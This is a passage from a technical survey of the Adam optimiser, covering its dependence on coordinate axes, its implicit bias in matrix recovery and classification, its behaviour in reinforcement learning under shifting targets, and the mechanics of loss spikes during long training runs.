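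| Weights that the rotation mixes | Effect on Adam |
|---|---|
| Those leading into the same neuron | None, or a slight gain on GPT-2 |
| Those leading out of the same neuron | Slower training |
| All those in a layer | Slower still |
| All those in the network | Slowest |

Adam therefore seems to gain little from giving different step sizes to weights that feed the same neuron. The useful differences in step size are between neurons and between layers.

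A full rotation also made Adam's second moments more alike. Each rotated gradient entry mixes many of the original ones, so its typical size is close to the overall average. Maes and colleagues conclude that rotated Adam does worse because its step sizes vary less. This is probably only part of the reason, because rotated Adam would be the same as AdaSGD if all the second moments were equal, yet Xie and colleagues found that rotated Adam did worse than AdaSGD.

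No existing theory predicts the whole pattern. The convergence proofs of Kingma and Ba and of Reddi and colleagues assume a cap on the largest gradient entry. A full rotation lowered that entry on GPT-2 from 0.88 to 0.015, which should have helped Adam, but training slowed. The sum of absolute Hessian entries is a better predictor, since it rose under the full rotation. But it also rose when Maes and colleagues mixed the weights leading into each neuron, which did not harm training.

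### A small turn that straightens a boundary

Rotating the data can also change what a trained network predicts. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues compared the optimisers on a task with three clusters of points in a plane. The negative class is one cluster on the horizontal axis, left of centre, and the positive class is two clusters on the right, one above the axis and one below. The best boundary bends around the negative cluster.

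Vasudeva and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Gradient descent turned every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis, which gives a straight vertical boundary. Sign descent takes equally large steps in the vertical and horizontal directions. Among the units that push the output towards the positive class, those that start above the axis end up pointing 45 degrees upwards and those that start below it 45 degrees downwards, so the boundary bends. The researchers proved both results for unlimited data, a simplified loss and fixed output weights. Adam's boundary also bent in runs with 5,000 examples and an ordinary classification loss.

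The bend improved test accuracy by only 0.32 percentage points. Adam's advantage was much larger on tasks where an easy feature is misleading. One task used handwritten digits with a patch whose colour matched the label in training but was swapped in the test images. Adam classified 86 per cent of these images correctly, against 67 per cent for SGD. Vasudeva and colleagues warn that a richer solution is not always better, because a preference for simple features can help when new data resemble the training data.

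DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, rotated the three clusters by π/32, or 5.6 degrees. Adam then learned a straight boundary that was further from the best one than gradient descent's. The rotation gives the direction that separates the classes a small vertical component, which sign descent enlarges to the size of the horizontal one. Every hidden unit ends up on the same 45-degree diagonal, and the boundary is perpendicular to it. Gradient descent's boundary rotates by 5.6 degrees with the data, so the two boundaries are about 39 degrees apart.

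DePavia and colleagues proved that for any rotation other than a multiple of 90 degrees, there are data on which sign descent ends at this diagonal. At 5.6 degrees, their proof applies only if the horizontal gap between the classes is more than 20 times the distance of each positive cluster from the axis. In their experiment the gap was 4.8 times that distance and Adam still learned the straight boundary, so the effect also occurs outside the conditions the proof covers. They used only the synthetic clusters, so their result does not show whether Adam would lose its larger advantage on the digits.

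### Nine optimisers and a rank-3 matrix

When many solutions fit the data equally well, the choice of axes can also affect which one training reaches. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied this by having each optimiser try to recover a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random weighted sums of its entries. A rank-3 matrix is a sum of three patterns, each a column of numbers times a row of numbers, with a strength called its singular value. Such a matrix has 1,600 entries, but 231 numbers determine it. Infinitely many matrices match the 462 sums, and most have a much higher rank.

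The model is a product, U times the transpose of V, where U and V are 40-by-40 matrices that start near zero. The loss only measures how well the product matches the sums, so any tendency towards low rank has to come from the optimiser.

Gradient descent has this preference because strong patterns grow first. In a simplified version with one pattern of strength w and target s, w grows at a rate proportional to w·(s − w). If two patterns start at 0.001 with targets of 1 and 0.1, the weak one has reached only 3 per cent of its target when the strong one reaches 99 per cent. If an optimiser instead grows the entries of U and V at a constant speed, the weak pattern reaches its target in less than a third of the time the strong one takes. Adam gives weak entries relatively large steps, so much of the strong-first ordering disappears.

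Applying the same rotation to the columns of U and V leaves their product, and therefore the loss, unchanged. An equivariant optimiser reaches the same product from the original and rotated starting points, while Adam can reach a different product from each.

Singh's nine optimisers include several not yet described. Scalar-Adam shares one second moment across all parameters, as AdaSGD does. Shampoo rescales each gradient matrix using accumulated records of its rows and columns. Lion, like Signum, moves by the sign of averaged gradients. Adafactor saves memory by storing only row and column totals of v. In the table, the recovery error is the answer's distance from the hidden matrix divided by that matrix's size, and the effective rank estimates how many patterns the answer uses.

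| Optimiser | Equivariant to this rotation | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 | 4.5 |
| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.201 | 5.4 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 | 7.0 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 | 10.6 |
| Signum | No | 0.445 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.543 | 10.7 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 | 14.4 |

These are averages over three runs, and every run fitted the measurements almost perfectly. The worst run of an equivariant method had an error of 0.313, narrowly below the 0.337 of the best run of any other method. Singh chose the learning rates that recovered the hidden matrix best, which is only possible when the matrix is already known. The choice hardly mattered for Adam, whose error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of learning rates.

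There are exceptions in both directions:

- Signum recovers the matrix almost exactly if its learning rate falls over 60,000 steps instead of 20,000, even though it is not equivariant.
- On larger matrices, Shampoo with a fixed stability constant did worse than Adam at four of the five sizes.
- Muon's error was 0.915, the worst of all, at the learning rate that fitted the measurements in the fewest steps.
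- An equivariant method of Singh's own design, which grows weak patterns quickly, had an error of 0.61.

Equivariance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for finding the low-rank answer. It guarantees that the choice of axes has no influence, but the answer also depends on how fast weak patterns grow relative to strong ones. With Signum and Shampoo excluded, the remaining seven methods fell into the same groups by average error on matrices up to 256 by 256.

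### Attention heads that start out identical

Language models contain the same symmetry. An attention head sets how much one word draws on another by multiplying a query vector by a key vector, and applying the same rotation to both vectors leaves the result unchanged. Singh used this to build two copies of a small transformer whose heads have differently rotated weights but compute exactly the same function. Singh then trained both copies on the same sums modulo 47, in the same order.

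After one step of Adam, the twins' outputs differed by 0.4 per cent, about 12,000 times the difference in a control pair whose weights differed only by tiny random changes. By the end of training, the matrices that determine the heads' attention scores differed by 56 per cent on average. The twins trained with SGD and scalar-Adam stayed together, up to rounding error. Muon's twins drifted apart late in training, but Singh attributes this to numerical instability because Muon's control pair drifted apart too.

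Twins trained with Adam differed by at most 0.23 percentage points in accuracy on held-out sums, and those trained on text ended with nearly the same loss. The differences between twins did matter when Singh averaged the weights of two text models. The loss rose by 0.052, even though Singh had first rotated one model to match the other as closely as possible. The same averaging did not raise the loss for twins trained with equivariant methods.

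Singh also compared the optimisers on filling in missing values in satellite and aerial images with many colour bands. Even at very small learning rates, the distance between Adam's completed matrix and gradient descent's was hundreds to thousands of times the distance between those of two gradient descent runs. But with the best learning rate for each method, Adam had clearly lower error on held-out values in four of twelve comparisons and gradient descent in one, while the other seven were too close to call. Real images are only approximately low-rank, so gradient descent's tendency towards low-rank solutions helps less there than on the hidden matrix.

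### Three ways to reduce the dependence

One remedy is to choose better axes and run Adam in them. Maes and colleagues took the axes from a singular value decomposition of each layer's gradient, which finds the gradient's strongest patterns, and updated them every 200 steps. GPT-2 trained faster this way than in its ordinary coordinates. SOAP is a practical optimiser based on the same idea. *Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes it as Adam running in axes that Shampoo computes.

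DePavia and colleagues compute their axes before training, from gradients at randomly chosen parameter values. They proved that any deterministic gradient method that uses these axes, which rotate with the data, learns a boundary that rotates with the data too. In their experiments, Adam with these axes recovered its bent boundary at every angle they tried. Adam also needed an ε of 3, far above the usual 10⁻⁸, but a large ε without the new axes left the boundary nearly straight. Their method builds a table with a row and a column for every parameter, which is impossible for a large network. SOAP avoids this by keeping two much smaller tables for each weight matrix.

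Rotating the coordinates still leaves the question of what to divide the gradient by. Liu and colleagues constructed a regression problem in which every parameter has a curvature of 1 in the ordinary axes, so dividing by these curvatures does nothing, although some combinations of parameters curve far more sharply. Adam copes with this problem when it uses all the data, because its steps overshoot until the gradients in each group of parameters have grown large enough to shrink the steps to a suitable length. With batches of one example, noise dominates the second moment and this adjustment disappears.

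Scalar-Adam shares one second moment across all coordinates, which removes the dependence on axes. It also approaches gradient descent's solution as the learning rate shrinks, and in one set of Singh's runs it cut Adam's recovery error from 0.570 to 0.201. When the shared and per-coordinate denominators were blended in different proportions, the error fell steadily as the shared part grew. However, scalar-Adam took about eight times as many steps as Adam to fit the measurements.

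Singh gave each row of U and V a single second moment, so step sizes still differed between rows but the method became equivariant to rotation of the columns. The error fell to 0.461, which closes about 30 per cent of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. That part of the gap comes from Adam's dependence on the axes, and the rest comes from the unequal step sizes.

Muon is equivariant to rotations that mix the rows or the columns of a weight matrix, but not to those that mix arbitrary entries or different layers. It recovers an exactly low-rank matrix better than gradient descent, but unlike gradient descent, it does not tend to learn strong patterns first. In Singh's tests, gradient descent did better once more than about 4 per cent of the hidden matrix's energy (the sum of its squared entries) lay outside the three main patterns.

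Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, explain that Muon can grow weak patterns quickly and still end at a low rank because it also removes unneeded patterns quickly. In their equations for a product of two matrices, an unneeded pattern of strength 0.01 takes 50 units of time to halve under gradient descent, while Muon removes it completely in 0.1 units. Sign descent removes it equally fast in their model, but the model assumes that the patterns line up with the axes, which makes sign descent and Muon take identical steps. Singh's hidden patterns point in random directions, which may be why Signum needs a much longer run to find them.

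### A defect or an advantage

For transformers, Adam's dependence on the axes is part of why it works well. Rotated Adam trains GPT-2 more slowly than ordinary Adam, even though the algorithm, the learning rate and the shape of the loss are the same. The ordinary coordinates reflect the network's structure. Activation functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, and each word has its own row of weights, so differences in word frequency line up with the coordinates. A full rotation mixes the weights of different neurons and words. The ordinary coordinates are still not the best ones, since GPT-2 trained faster in the axes that Maes and colleagues computed from its gradients.

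Adam's dependence on the axes has no such benefit when the axes are arbitrary. The columns of U and V in Singh's model are interchangeable, as are the directions inside an attention head, and random starting weights favour no direction in either. Adam's solution then depends partly on the weights' random starting values, although the different solutions were about equally good on the attention tasks.

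The three-cluster task lies between these cases. Its two axes are meaningful only because its designers placed the clusters along them, and Adam's advantage disappeared after a rotation of 5.6 degrees. The max-norm margin that Adam favours in linear classifiers also depends on the axes, since rotating a weight vector changes its largest entry but not its length. Ordinary data preparation can rotate the data too, for example by replacing the input features with their principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Such a rotation can change the classifier that Adam learns, but it changes the one that gradient descent learns only through the random starting weights.

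## Reinforcement learning and other problems that change during training

In reinforcement learning, the problem keeps changing while the optimiser works on it. An agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward, creates its own training data, so the data change as its behaviour improves. Most agents also learn partly from their own predictions. A typical agent trains a network to predict the total future reward from a given situation. The training target is the reward from the agent's next move plus the network's prediction for the situation that follows, so the agent doesn't have to wait to see the total. Every update to the network changes its predictions, and therefore the targets.

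In two common reinforcement learning algorithms, the training problem changes suddenly. DQN (deep Q-network), which learns to play Atari video games, computes its targets with a frozen copy of the network and refreshes the copy every thousand steps or more. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) collects a batch of experience, typically makes about 16 updates on it, and then replaces it with a new batch. Between changes, training is much like optimising a fixed problem, but the gradients can shift abruptly at each change.

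### The overshoot after a sudden change

Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out what Adam does when gradients suddenly grow. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been g for so long that m equals g and v equals g². The gradient then jumps to k·g and stays there. After n steps at the new size, the old gradient still has weight β1ⁿ in m and β2ⁿ in v:

- m = g·(β1ⁿ + k·(1 − β1ⁿ))
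- v = g²·(β2ⁿ + k²·(1 − β2ⁿ))

Bias correction has almost no effect here, because t is so large that 1 − β1ᵗ and 1 − β2ᵗ are practically 1. If k is very large, the old gradient has little effect on the update and k cancels, so the update is about (1 − β1ⁿ)/√(1 − β2ⁿ) times the learning rate.

With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the first update is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 times its normal size. Because m adjusts so much faster than v, the update peaks at about 6.6 times its normal size on the twelfth step and is still 3.2 times too large on the hundredth. Over those hundred steps, the parameter moves about 4.7 times as far as it normally would. (The same arithmetic can produce spikes on a fixed problem.)

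Bias correction prevents a similar overshoot at the start of training, but it depends on t, which counts steps from the beginning of the run. Ellis and colleagues' method, Adam-Rel, therefore resets t to zero at every change of problem and leaves m and v unchanged. This multiplies Adam's update by √(1 − β2ⁿ)/(1 − β1ⁿ), which exactly cancels the overshoot from a very large jump.

| Steps since the change | Adam after a very large jump | Adam-Rel after the same jump | Adam-Rel if gradients stay the same |
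|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 6.57 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 1 | 0.80 |

The multiplier in the last column doesn't depend on the gradients, so as long as ε is negligible, Adam-Rel is the same as Adam with a learning-rate schedule that restarts at each change. Ellis and colleagues note the resemblance. The schedule mostly lowers the learning rate over PPO's 16 steps and mostly raises it over DQN's longer intervals, like the warm-up at the start of many training runs.

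### Tests on games

Ellis and colleagues first trained DQN on Atari-10, a set of ten games whose results predict the median score on the full set of 57. They trained each method for 40 million frames and tuned its learning rate separately. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100 per cent, Adam-Rel reached 65.7 per cent and Adam 28.8 per cent. A full reset, which also sets m and v to zero at each change, reached only 23.5 per cent. Adam-Rel also beat Adam when the frozen copy followed the network gradually, but it scored lower than it did with sudden refreshes.

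They then trained PPO for a billion steps on Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which the player unlocks achievements. Adam-Rel and Adam unlocked similar numbers of achievements, but Adam-Rel scored clearly higher on a measure that gives more weight to rare ones. It was also better at the two hardest, collecting diamonds and eating a plant. Full resets did far worse than either.

Ellis and colleagues compared PPO with Adam-Rel to PPO with Adam on Atari-57, leaving out two games on which every method scored zero. Adam-Rel did better on 33 of the other 55. The two were similar in the lower half of the range of scores, but at the 75th percentile Adam-Rel reached 338 per cent and Adam 220 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came on games where Adam already played well.

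The overshoot is probably not the main reason for these gains, at least with PPO. Ellis and colleagues found that on Craftax-Classic, the overall gradient size under Adam rose by only about 29 per cent after each new batch, then fell below its starting level. By their formula, a lasting rise of 29 per cent makes Adam's steps at most 27 per cent too long. Gradients may jump more for individual parameters than for the network as a whole, but the average jump is far from the case of a very large k.

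The tuned learning rates also suggest that Adam-Rel's benefit on Atari does not come from preventing large steps after a change. PPO used a learning rate of 0.002 with Adam-Rel and 0.00025 with Adam on Atari. Given the same m and v, Adam-Rel's steps were therefore about 2.5 times as long as Adam's just after each change and about 1.2 times as long twelve steps later. On Craftax, the rates were 0.001 with Adam-Rel and 0.0003 with Adam, so Adam-Rel's steps started at about Adam's length and fell to about half of it. The runs also differed in how they limited large gradients and in one other PPO setting, so they do not isolate the effect of resetting t.

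Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that their model exaggerates the jump. They suggest that Adam-Rel helps by preventing overshoot when a jump is large and by acting as a quick learning-rate decay when it is not. Comparing it with an ordinary learning-rate schedule that restarts at each batch would help to separate the two effects, but they did not do this.

### Out-of-date averages

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2021) had earlier attributed the problem to the first moment. *Correcting Momentum in Temporal Difference Learning* points out that momentum always averages gradients computed at slightly old parameters. When an agent learns from its own predictions, those gradients are also out of date because the targets have changed since.

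Bengio and colleagues measured the harm by comparing ordinary momentum with a computationally demanding ideal version that recomputes every recent gradient at the current parameters. On supervised tasks, where the targets are fixed, the ideal version helped very little, and on photographs of house numbers it did worse. It clearly helped when a network had to predict future reward in Mountain Car, a small control task, and so did an approximation that needs less computation. There was no benefit with a simple model whose predictions hardly drifted, but the benefit grew as they changed the model to drift more.

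This supports their account for prediction, but the correction helped little or not at all in two algorithms that also choose actions, one of them PPO. Bengio and colleagues suspect that other problems, such as poor exploration, matter more there. Most of their tests used momentum without Adam's denominator, so they provide little evidence about v.

Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, extended the idea to Adam's whole state. They trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on 12 Atari games and set m, v and t to zero whenever they refreshed the frozen copy. This raised the median score at every refresh interval they tried, except when they refreshed and reset after every step, which turns Adam into sign descent. Resetting at random moments, equally often on average, helped less. On 55 games, the agent with resets had higher mean and median scores than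 the one without, but its refresh interval was also shorter, at 1,000 steps instead of 8,000.

They then reset the two moments separately. Resetting only m did not help, resetting only v helped a lot, and resetting both was best. This is probably because v has a longer memory than m, so gradients from before the change affect it for thousands of steps. Resets also helped RMSProp, which has no first moment, so an outdated m cannot be the whole problem.

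Asadi and colleagues also measured the cosine of the angle between m and the latest gradient, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.389 just before a refresh and −0.002 just after, which would make the old average irrelevant to the new problem but not opposed to it. However, the drop may come partly from how they measured it. In their algorithm, m already includes the latest gradient, and even an average of pure noise with β1 = 0.9 has a cosine of about 0.44 with its own latest entry. The near-zero value after the refresh therefore suggests that they compared the new gradient with an m that did not yet include it.

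### Mismatched memories

The overshoot happens only when v has a longer memory than m, so another remedy is to set β1 equal to β2. According to Ellis and colleagues, Shibhansh Dohare, Qingfeng Lan and Rupam Mahmood proposed this in 2023 to prevent agents from collapsing when training runs much longer than usual. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, prove that m² never exceeds v, whatever the gradients, if and only if β1 = β2. Each past gradient then has the same weight in m as in v, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so no step can be longer than the learning rate. On the nth step after a very large jump in the gradients, the update is √(1 − βⁿ) times the learning rate, which starts at 0.32 for β = 0.9 and rises towards 1 without overshooting.

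Equal settings therefore remove the overshoot completely, yet they did not improve on ordinary Adam in Ellis and colleagues' PPO experiments on Craftax or Atari-57. This counts against both mismatched memories and the overshoot itself as the main cause of Adam's poorer scores there, because removing them should have helped. It does not refute Dohare and colleagues' findings, which came from much longer runs than the standard lengths Ellis and colleagues used.

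The evidence on full resets conflicts. They helped Rainbow in Asadi and colleagues' experiments, but did worse than plain Adam in Ellis and colleagues' DQN and PPO experiments. They also did worse than Adam when Ellis and colleagues ran DQN on the 12 games that Asadi and colleagues had used. The scores with resets roughly matched those of Asadi and colleagues, so the two groups mostly disagree about how well Adam does without resets. They used different game settings, and Ellis and colleagues trained for a third as long. On these 12 games, Adam-Rel beat Adam on the average of the middle half, but not on the median.

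The time between resets probably matters too. If PPO resets everything for each batch, v never averages more than about 16 gradients, too few to estimate their typical size when they are noisy. DQN and Rainbow have hundreds or thousands of updates between resets to rebuild that estimate. This would explain why full resets harm PPO so much, and it fits Rainbow's failure when Adam is reset after every step.

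Ellis and colleagues show that an agent can improve without discarding the averages. Adam-Rel keeps both and does better than discarding them, which they conclude contradicts the theory of out-of-date averages. But in DQN, Adam-Rel also takes its shortest steps soon after each change, when m and v are most out of date, so it may limit the damage they do. Asadi and colleagues' algorithm also resets t, although Ellis and colleagues write that Asadi and colleagues did not consider doing so. Asadi and colleagues explain that bias correction would otherwise have almost no effect. Some of the gain that they attributed to clean averages may therefore come from resetting t.

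### Losing the ability to learn

The experiments so far measure how well an agent scores on one game. Networks that train on a long sequence of tasks can also become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, which means doing badly on old tasks. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found loss of plasticity in agents that cycled through a series of Atari games.

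Networks can lose their ability to learn new tasks even when they are trained without Adam. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used SGD with momentum to train a convolutional network on thousands of tasks in turn, each of which required it to distinguish two classes of ImageNet photographs. The tasks were equally hard on average, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network was learning less well. Its accuracy was up to 88 per cent on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear classifier, or worse. Many units had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become similar to one another.

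Adam made the loss of plasticity worse in Dohare and colleagues' supervised experiments. In reinforcement learning, they used PPO with Adam to train a simulated ant to walk, changing the floor's friction every two million steps. PPO did well until the first change, then kept getting worse. A specially tuned Adam did much better but still declined after the first two changes. Training stayed effective when they added a penalty on large weights and kept replacing a few of the least-used units with new random ones. Even when the friction never changed, the ant trained with standard PPO improved for only about three million steps, and by 20 million it was failing in every episode.

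Researchers attribute part of the loss to Adam but do not seem to have measured how much. *SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) lists three known mechanisms: out-of-date optimiser averages, inactive units, and growing weights, which make each update relatively smaller in networks that normalise their layers. It adds a fourth, in which weight matrices come to stretch some directions far more than others, which weakens the learning signal to earlier layers. The ant results suggest that Adam's settings can account for a large share of a collapse, but the ImageNet results show that a severe loss can also occur without Adam.

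The optimiser's contribution to a given failure may be anywhere from very small to decisive. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, trace some of PPO's plateaus to samples that no longer represent the true objective well, rather than to any known optimisation problem. *AdamO* (2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. These agents' value predictions can grow without limit, and the paper's analysis shows that Adam's own dynamics can start or suppress this growth.

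How suddenly the task changes also matters. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, blended each task into the next on two image and two text benchmarks, and found much less loss of plasticity than with abrupt switches. Most benchmarks switch abruptly, so they may exaggerate the problem for applications where conditions change slowly. Gradual change would also reduce any overshoot in Adam, but Liu and Mou explain their result by arguing that gradient descent can follow a good minimum when the loss function changes a little at a time.

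### Noise against drift

Sahu, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Adapt or Forget*, give a theory of when Adam's memory helps on a moving problem. They let the best point move by up to Δ at each step, add noise of size σ to the gradients, and bound the squared distance between the parameters and the best point. After enough steps, SGD's bound has two main terms (leaving out constants and logarithms):

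- a drift term, Δ²/(α²μ²)
- a noise term, α·d·σ²/μ

Here α is the learning rate, d is the number of parameters and μ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Larger steps follow the moving target better but let in more noise. Adam's bound has the same drift term, with μ now measured after Adam's rescaling, and three others:

- an error from old gradients in m, β1²·L²R²/(μ²ε²)
- the noise left in m, d·σ²·(1 − β1)/((1 + β1)·μ²ε²)
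- an error from the changing denominator, (1 − β2)·(L²R² + d·σ²)²/(μ²ε⁴)

L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, and R is the width of the region that the parameters may occupy. With β1 = 0.9, averaging cuts the noise in m to a nineteenth of its value at β1 = 0, but β1², which multiplies the error from old gradients, is 0.81. With β1 = 0.5, the noise falls only to a third, but β1² is 0.25. A long memory therefore helps most when noise dominates, and for some settings Adam's bound is then better than SGD's. When drift dominates, SGD has little noise to average away and none of Adam's extra errors, so it can track the target better.

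Both results are upper bounds, so the true errors may be much smaller. For instance, the term for Adam's error from old gradients does not contain Δ, so it remains in the bound even if the target never moves. The theorem also requires a learning rate of at most με²/(4L²). With μ and L both equal to 1 and ε at its default of 10⁻⁸, that is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, far too small for any real training run. The theory therefore indicates the direction of each effect better than its size.

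Sahu and colleagues compared SGD with Adam on four artificial problems, including a least-squares fit, a small network that learns to imitate another, and a matrix factorisation. In each, the target moved in random directions. SGD did better when the target moved quickly and there was little noise, and Adam did better when the target moved slowly and there was a lot of noise.

The bound also gives a reason for raising ε, which practitioners already do. All three of Adam's extra terms shrink as ε grows, though ε also affects μ. Sahu and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Clare Lyle and others from 2023, in which raising ε made Adam more stable after task changes. The overshoot gives a more concrete reason. Suppose a parameter's gradient has settled at 10⁻⁷ and jumps a hundredfold to 10⁻⁵. With ε = 10⁻⁸, Adam's steps peak at about 6.5 learning rates. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a common choice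 for PPO, they never reach a full learning rate, because ε is larger than √v for the first several hundred steps. The drawback is that Adam's steps before the jump are only 1 per cent of the learning rate, so it hardly adapts to small gradients. If the gradients are already much larger than ε, raising ε to 10⁻⁵ does almost nothing.

The other common adjustment is to lower β2, which shortens the memory in v. Ellis and colleagues report that when Lyle and colleagues did this, the share of inactive units stopped growing. The opposite advice, to raise β2 to secure convergence, applies to problems that stay the same. In Sahu and colleagues' bound, a larger β2 reduces the lasting error from the denominator but makes early errors fade more slowly, so the best value depends on how long the problem stays roughly constant.

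Despite Adam's problems, SGD is not the obvious choice for reinforcement learning, where the targets drift and the gradients are noisy. Asadi and colleagues describe plain SGD as ineffective in deep reinforcement learning. The original DQN used RMSProp, and Rainbow used Adam with ε = 0.00015, 15,000 times the usual default.

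## Loss spikes after long, stable training

Adam's steps can also become too long on a problem that never changes, because v keeps falling as training succeeds. The loss goes down smoothly for a long time, then suddenly spikes. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a language model with about 300 billion parameters, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark results close to random guessing.

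Loss spikes can add weeks to a training run. According to *ZClip* (2025), one 540-billion-parameter run had more than 20 of them, and after each one the engineers went back to a saved copy of the model and skipped several hundred batches. Another team needed 30 extra days and 129 megawatt-hours to deal with spikes in a 65-billion-parameter model. Spikes are still common, and they can come late in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that in the training of a 32-billion-parameter open model, 48 per cent of the spikes came after the first 40 per cent of the run, whereas nearly all of its predecessor's had come before then. The overall size of the gradient gave little warning of them.

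### How a shrinking gradient leads to a spike

Adam can produce a spike on the simplest curved loss, θ²/2, whose gradient is θ and whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, traced it step by step:

1. As θ approaches zero, the gradient becomes negligible. v then falls by the factor β2 at every step.
2. The effective step size α/√v therefore grows exponentially.
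3. Without momentum, each step multiplies θ by 1 − α/√v, so θ starts to grow once α/√v exceeds 2. Momentum raises this limit to 2(1 + β1)/(1 − β1), which is 38 at β1 = 0.9.
4. θ now overshoots by more each time, but v rises only when the squared gradient is larger than v itself. Until then the steps keep getting longer.
5. The gradient finally overtakes √v, v jumps, the steps shrink and the loss falls again.

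In simulations with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99, the loss spiked when α/√v reached about 38, regardless of the learning rate. In one run, α/√v crossed this limit at step 782, and v kept falling until step 845.

The stable period can be so long because √v falls slowly. With α = 0.001, the limit corresponds to a √v of 0.000026. If √v is 0.1 when the gradient becomes negligible, it takes about 1,600 steps to fall that far at β2 = 0.99 and about 16,000 at β2 = 0.999. A much smaller β2 lets v react at once. With β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5, Adam made small, steady oscillations and did not spike.

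Bai, Zhou and colleagues proved that this cycle occurs on θ²/2 without momentum. They also proved that a learning rate falling like 1/tᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, cannot keep Adam below the limit forever if β2 is close enough to 1. Learning-rate decay should still make the spikes smaller. On this loss, with ε = 0, shrinking both the starting point and the learning rate tenfold gives the same path at a tenth of the size, so the recurring spikes should be a hundred times smaller in loss.

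They found the same pattern in neural networks. A transformer with about 10 million parameters had seven spikes when trained with β2 = 0.999. Before each spike, the size of v for the word embeddings and parts of the attention layers was multiplied by 0.999003 at each step. This is almost exactly β2, so new gradients were contributing almost nothing. In a transformer with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), lowering β2 consistently reduced the number of spikes.

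Their spike predictor is less convincing. It compares the curvature along the gradient, after Adam's division, with 2/α. A version that takes the lowest value over three consecutive steps matched all seven spikes. But the formula is derived from the condition for a step to raise the loss, which partly guarantees a match, and the three-step version uses the value from the following step.

### Why x² spikes and x⁴ converges

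The growth in step size that causes spikes can also be useful. *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares Adam on x²/2 and on x⁴/4, which is much flatter near its minimum. The comparison uses exact gradients, a constant learning rate and ε set to zero.

On x⁴/4 the gradient is x³, so, ignoring momentum, each step shortens x by the fraction α·x²/√v. As √v falls, this fraction grows and x shrinks faster, which lowers x² and brings the fraction back down. The fraction settles when x² and √v fall at the same rate, so that x is multiplied by β2^(1/4) at each step. At β2 = 0.99 each step removes about 0.25 per cent of x, far below the 200 per cent at which x would start to grow. On x²/2 the fraction is α/√v, which has no x² factor to offset the fall in √v, so it grows until Adam becomes unstable.

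Adam is therefore much faster than gradient descent on x⁴/4. At β2 = 0.99 it reduces x tenfold about every 900 steps, however small x already is. Under gradient descent x falls like 1/√t, so each further tenfold reduction takes about 100 times as many steps as all the training before it.

Momentum can upset the balance. Bai, Zhao and colleagues found three regimes on x⁴/4, for any β2 above 0.0625:

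| Condition | Range of β2 when β1 = 0.9 | What Adam does |
|---|---|---|
| β1 < β2 | Above 0.9 | Converges exponentially fast |
| β2 < β1 < β2^0.75 | 0.869 to 0.9 | Converges fast at first, then spikes |
| β1 > β2^0.75 | Below 0.869 | Hovers around the minimum, like sign descent |

A grid of 100,000-step runs closely matched these boundaries. In the stable region, the loss reached about 10⁻³⁰⁰. The region is larger for flatter functions such as x⁶. All the common settings lie inside it, since people nearly always choose β2 larger than β1.

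Adam has no stable regime on x²/2. Real networks have both sharp and flat directions, and when Bai, Zhao and colleagues combined quadratic and quartic terms, Adam stayed fast in the flat directions, but the quadratic directions could cause spikes. Lowering β2 to prevent spikes can also cause them. On x⁴/4, a lower β2 speeds up convergence as long as it stays above β1, but a β2 slightly below β1 causes spikes.

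### The edge of stability

Training can also stay at the stability limit for a long time without spiking. With ordinary gradient descent on a neural network, the largest curvature tends to rise to about 2/α and then hover there while the loss falls unevenly, which researchers call the edge of stability. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2022) extended this finding to adaptive methods, for which the relevant curvature is measured after dividing each coordinate by √v.

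Cohen's later work, *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), describes the average path of training under these oscillations. It tests RMSProp on convolutional networks, a vision transformer, a recurrent network and Mamba (a newer design for sequences). Most of these tests use learning rates around 0.00001 with β2 = 0.95.

This account and that of Bai, Zhou and colleagues are compatible because both use essentially the same limit. They differ on what happens once the curvature exceeds it. If v reacts quickly, the curvature after division returns to the limit and the loss only wobbles. If v reacts slowly, the curvature stays above the limit for many steps and the wobble grows into a spike.

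### Stalled layers in very large models

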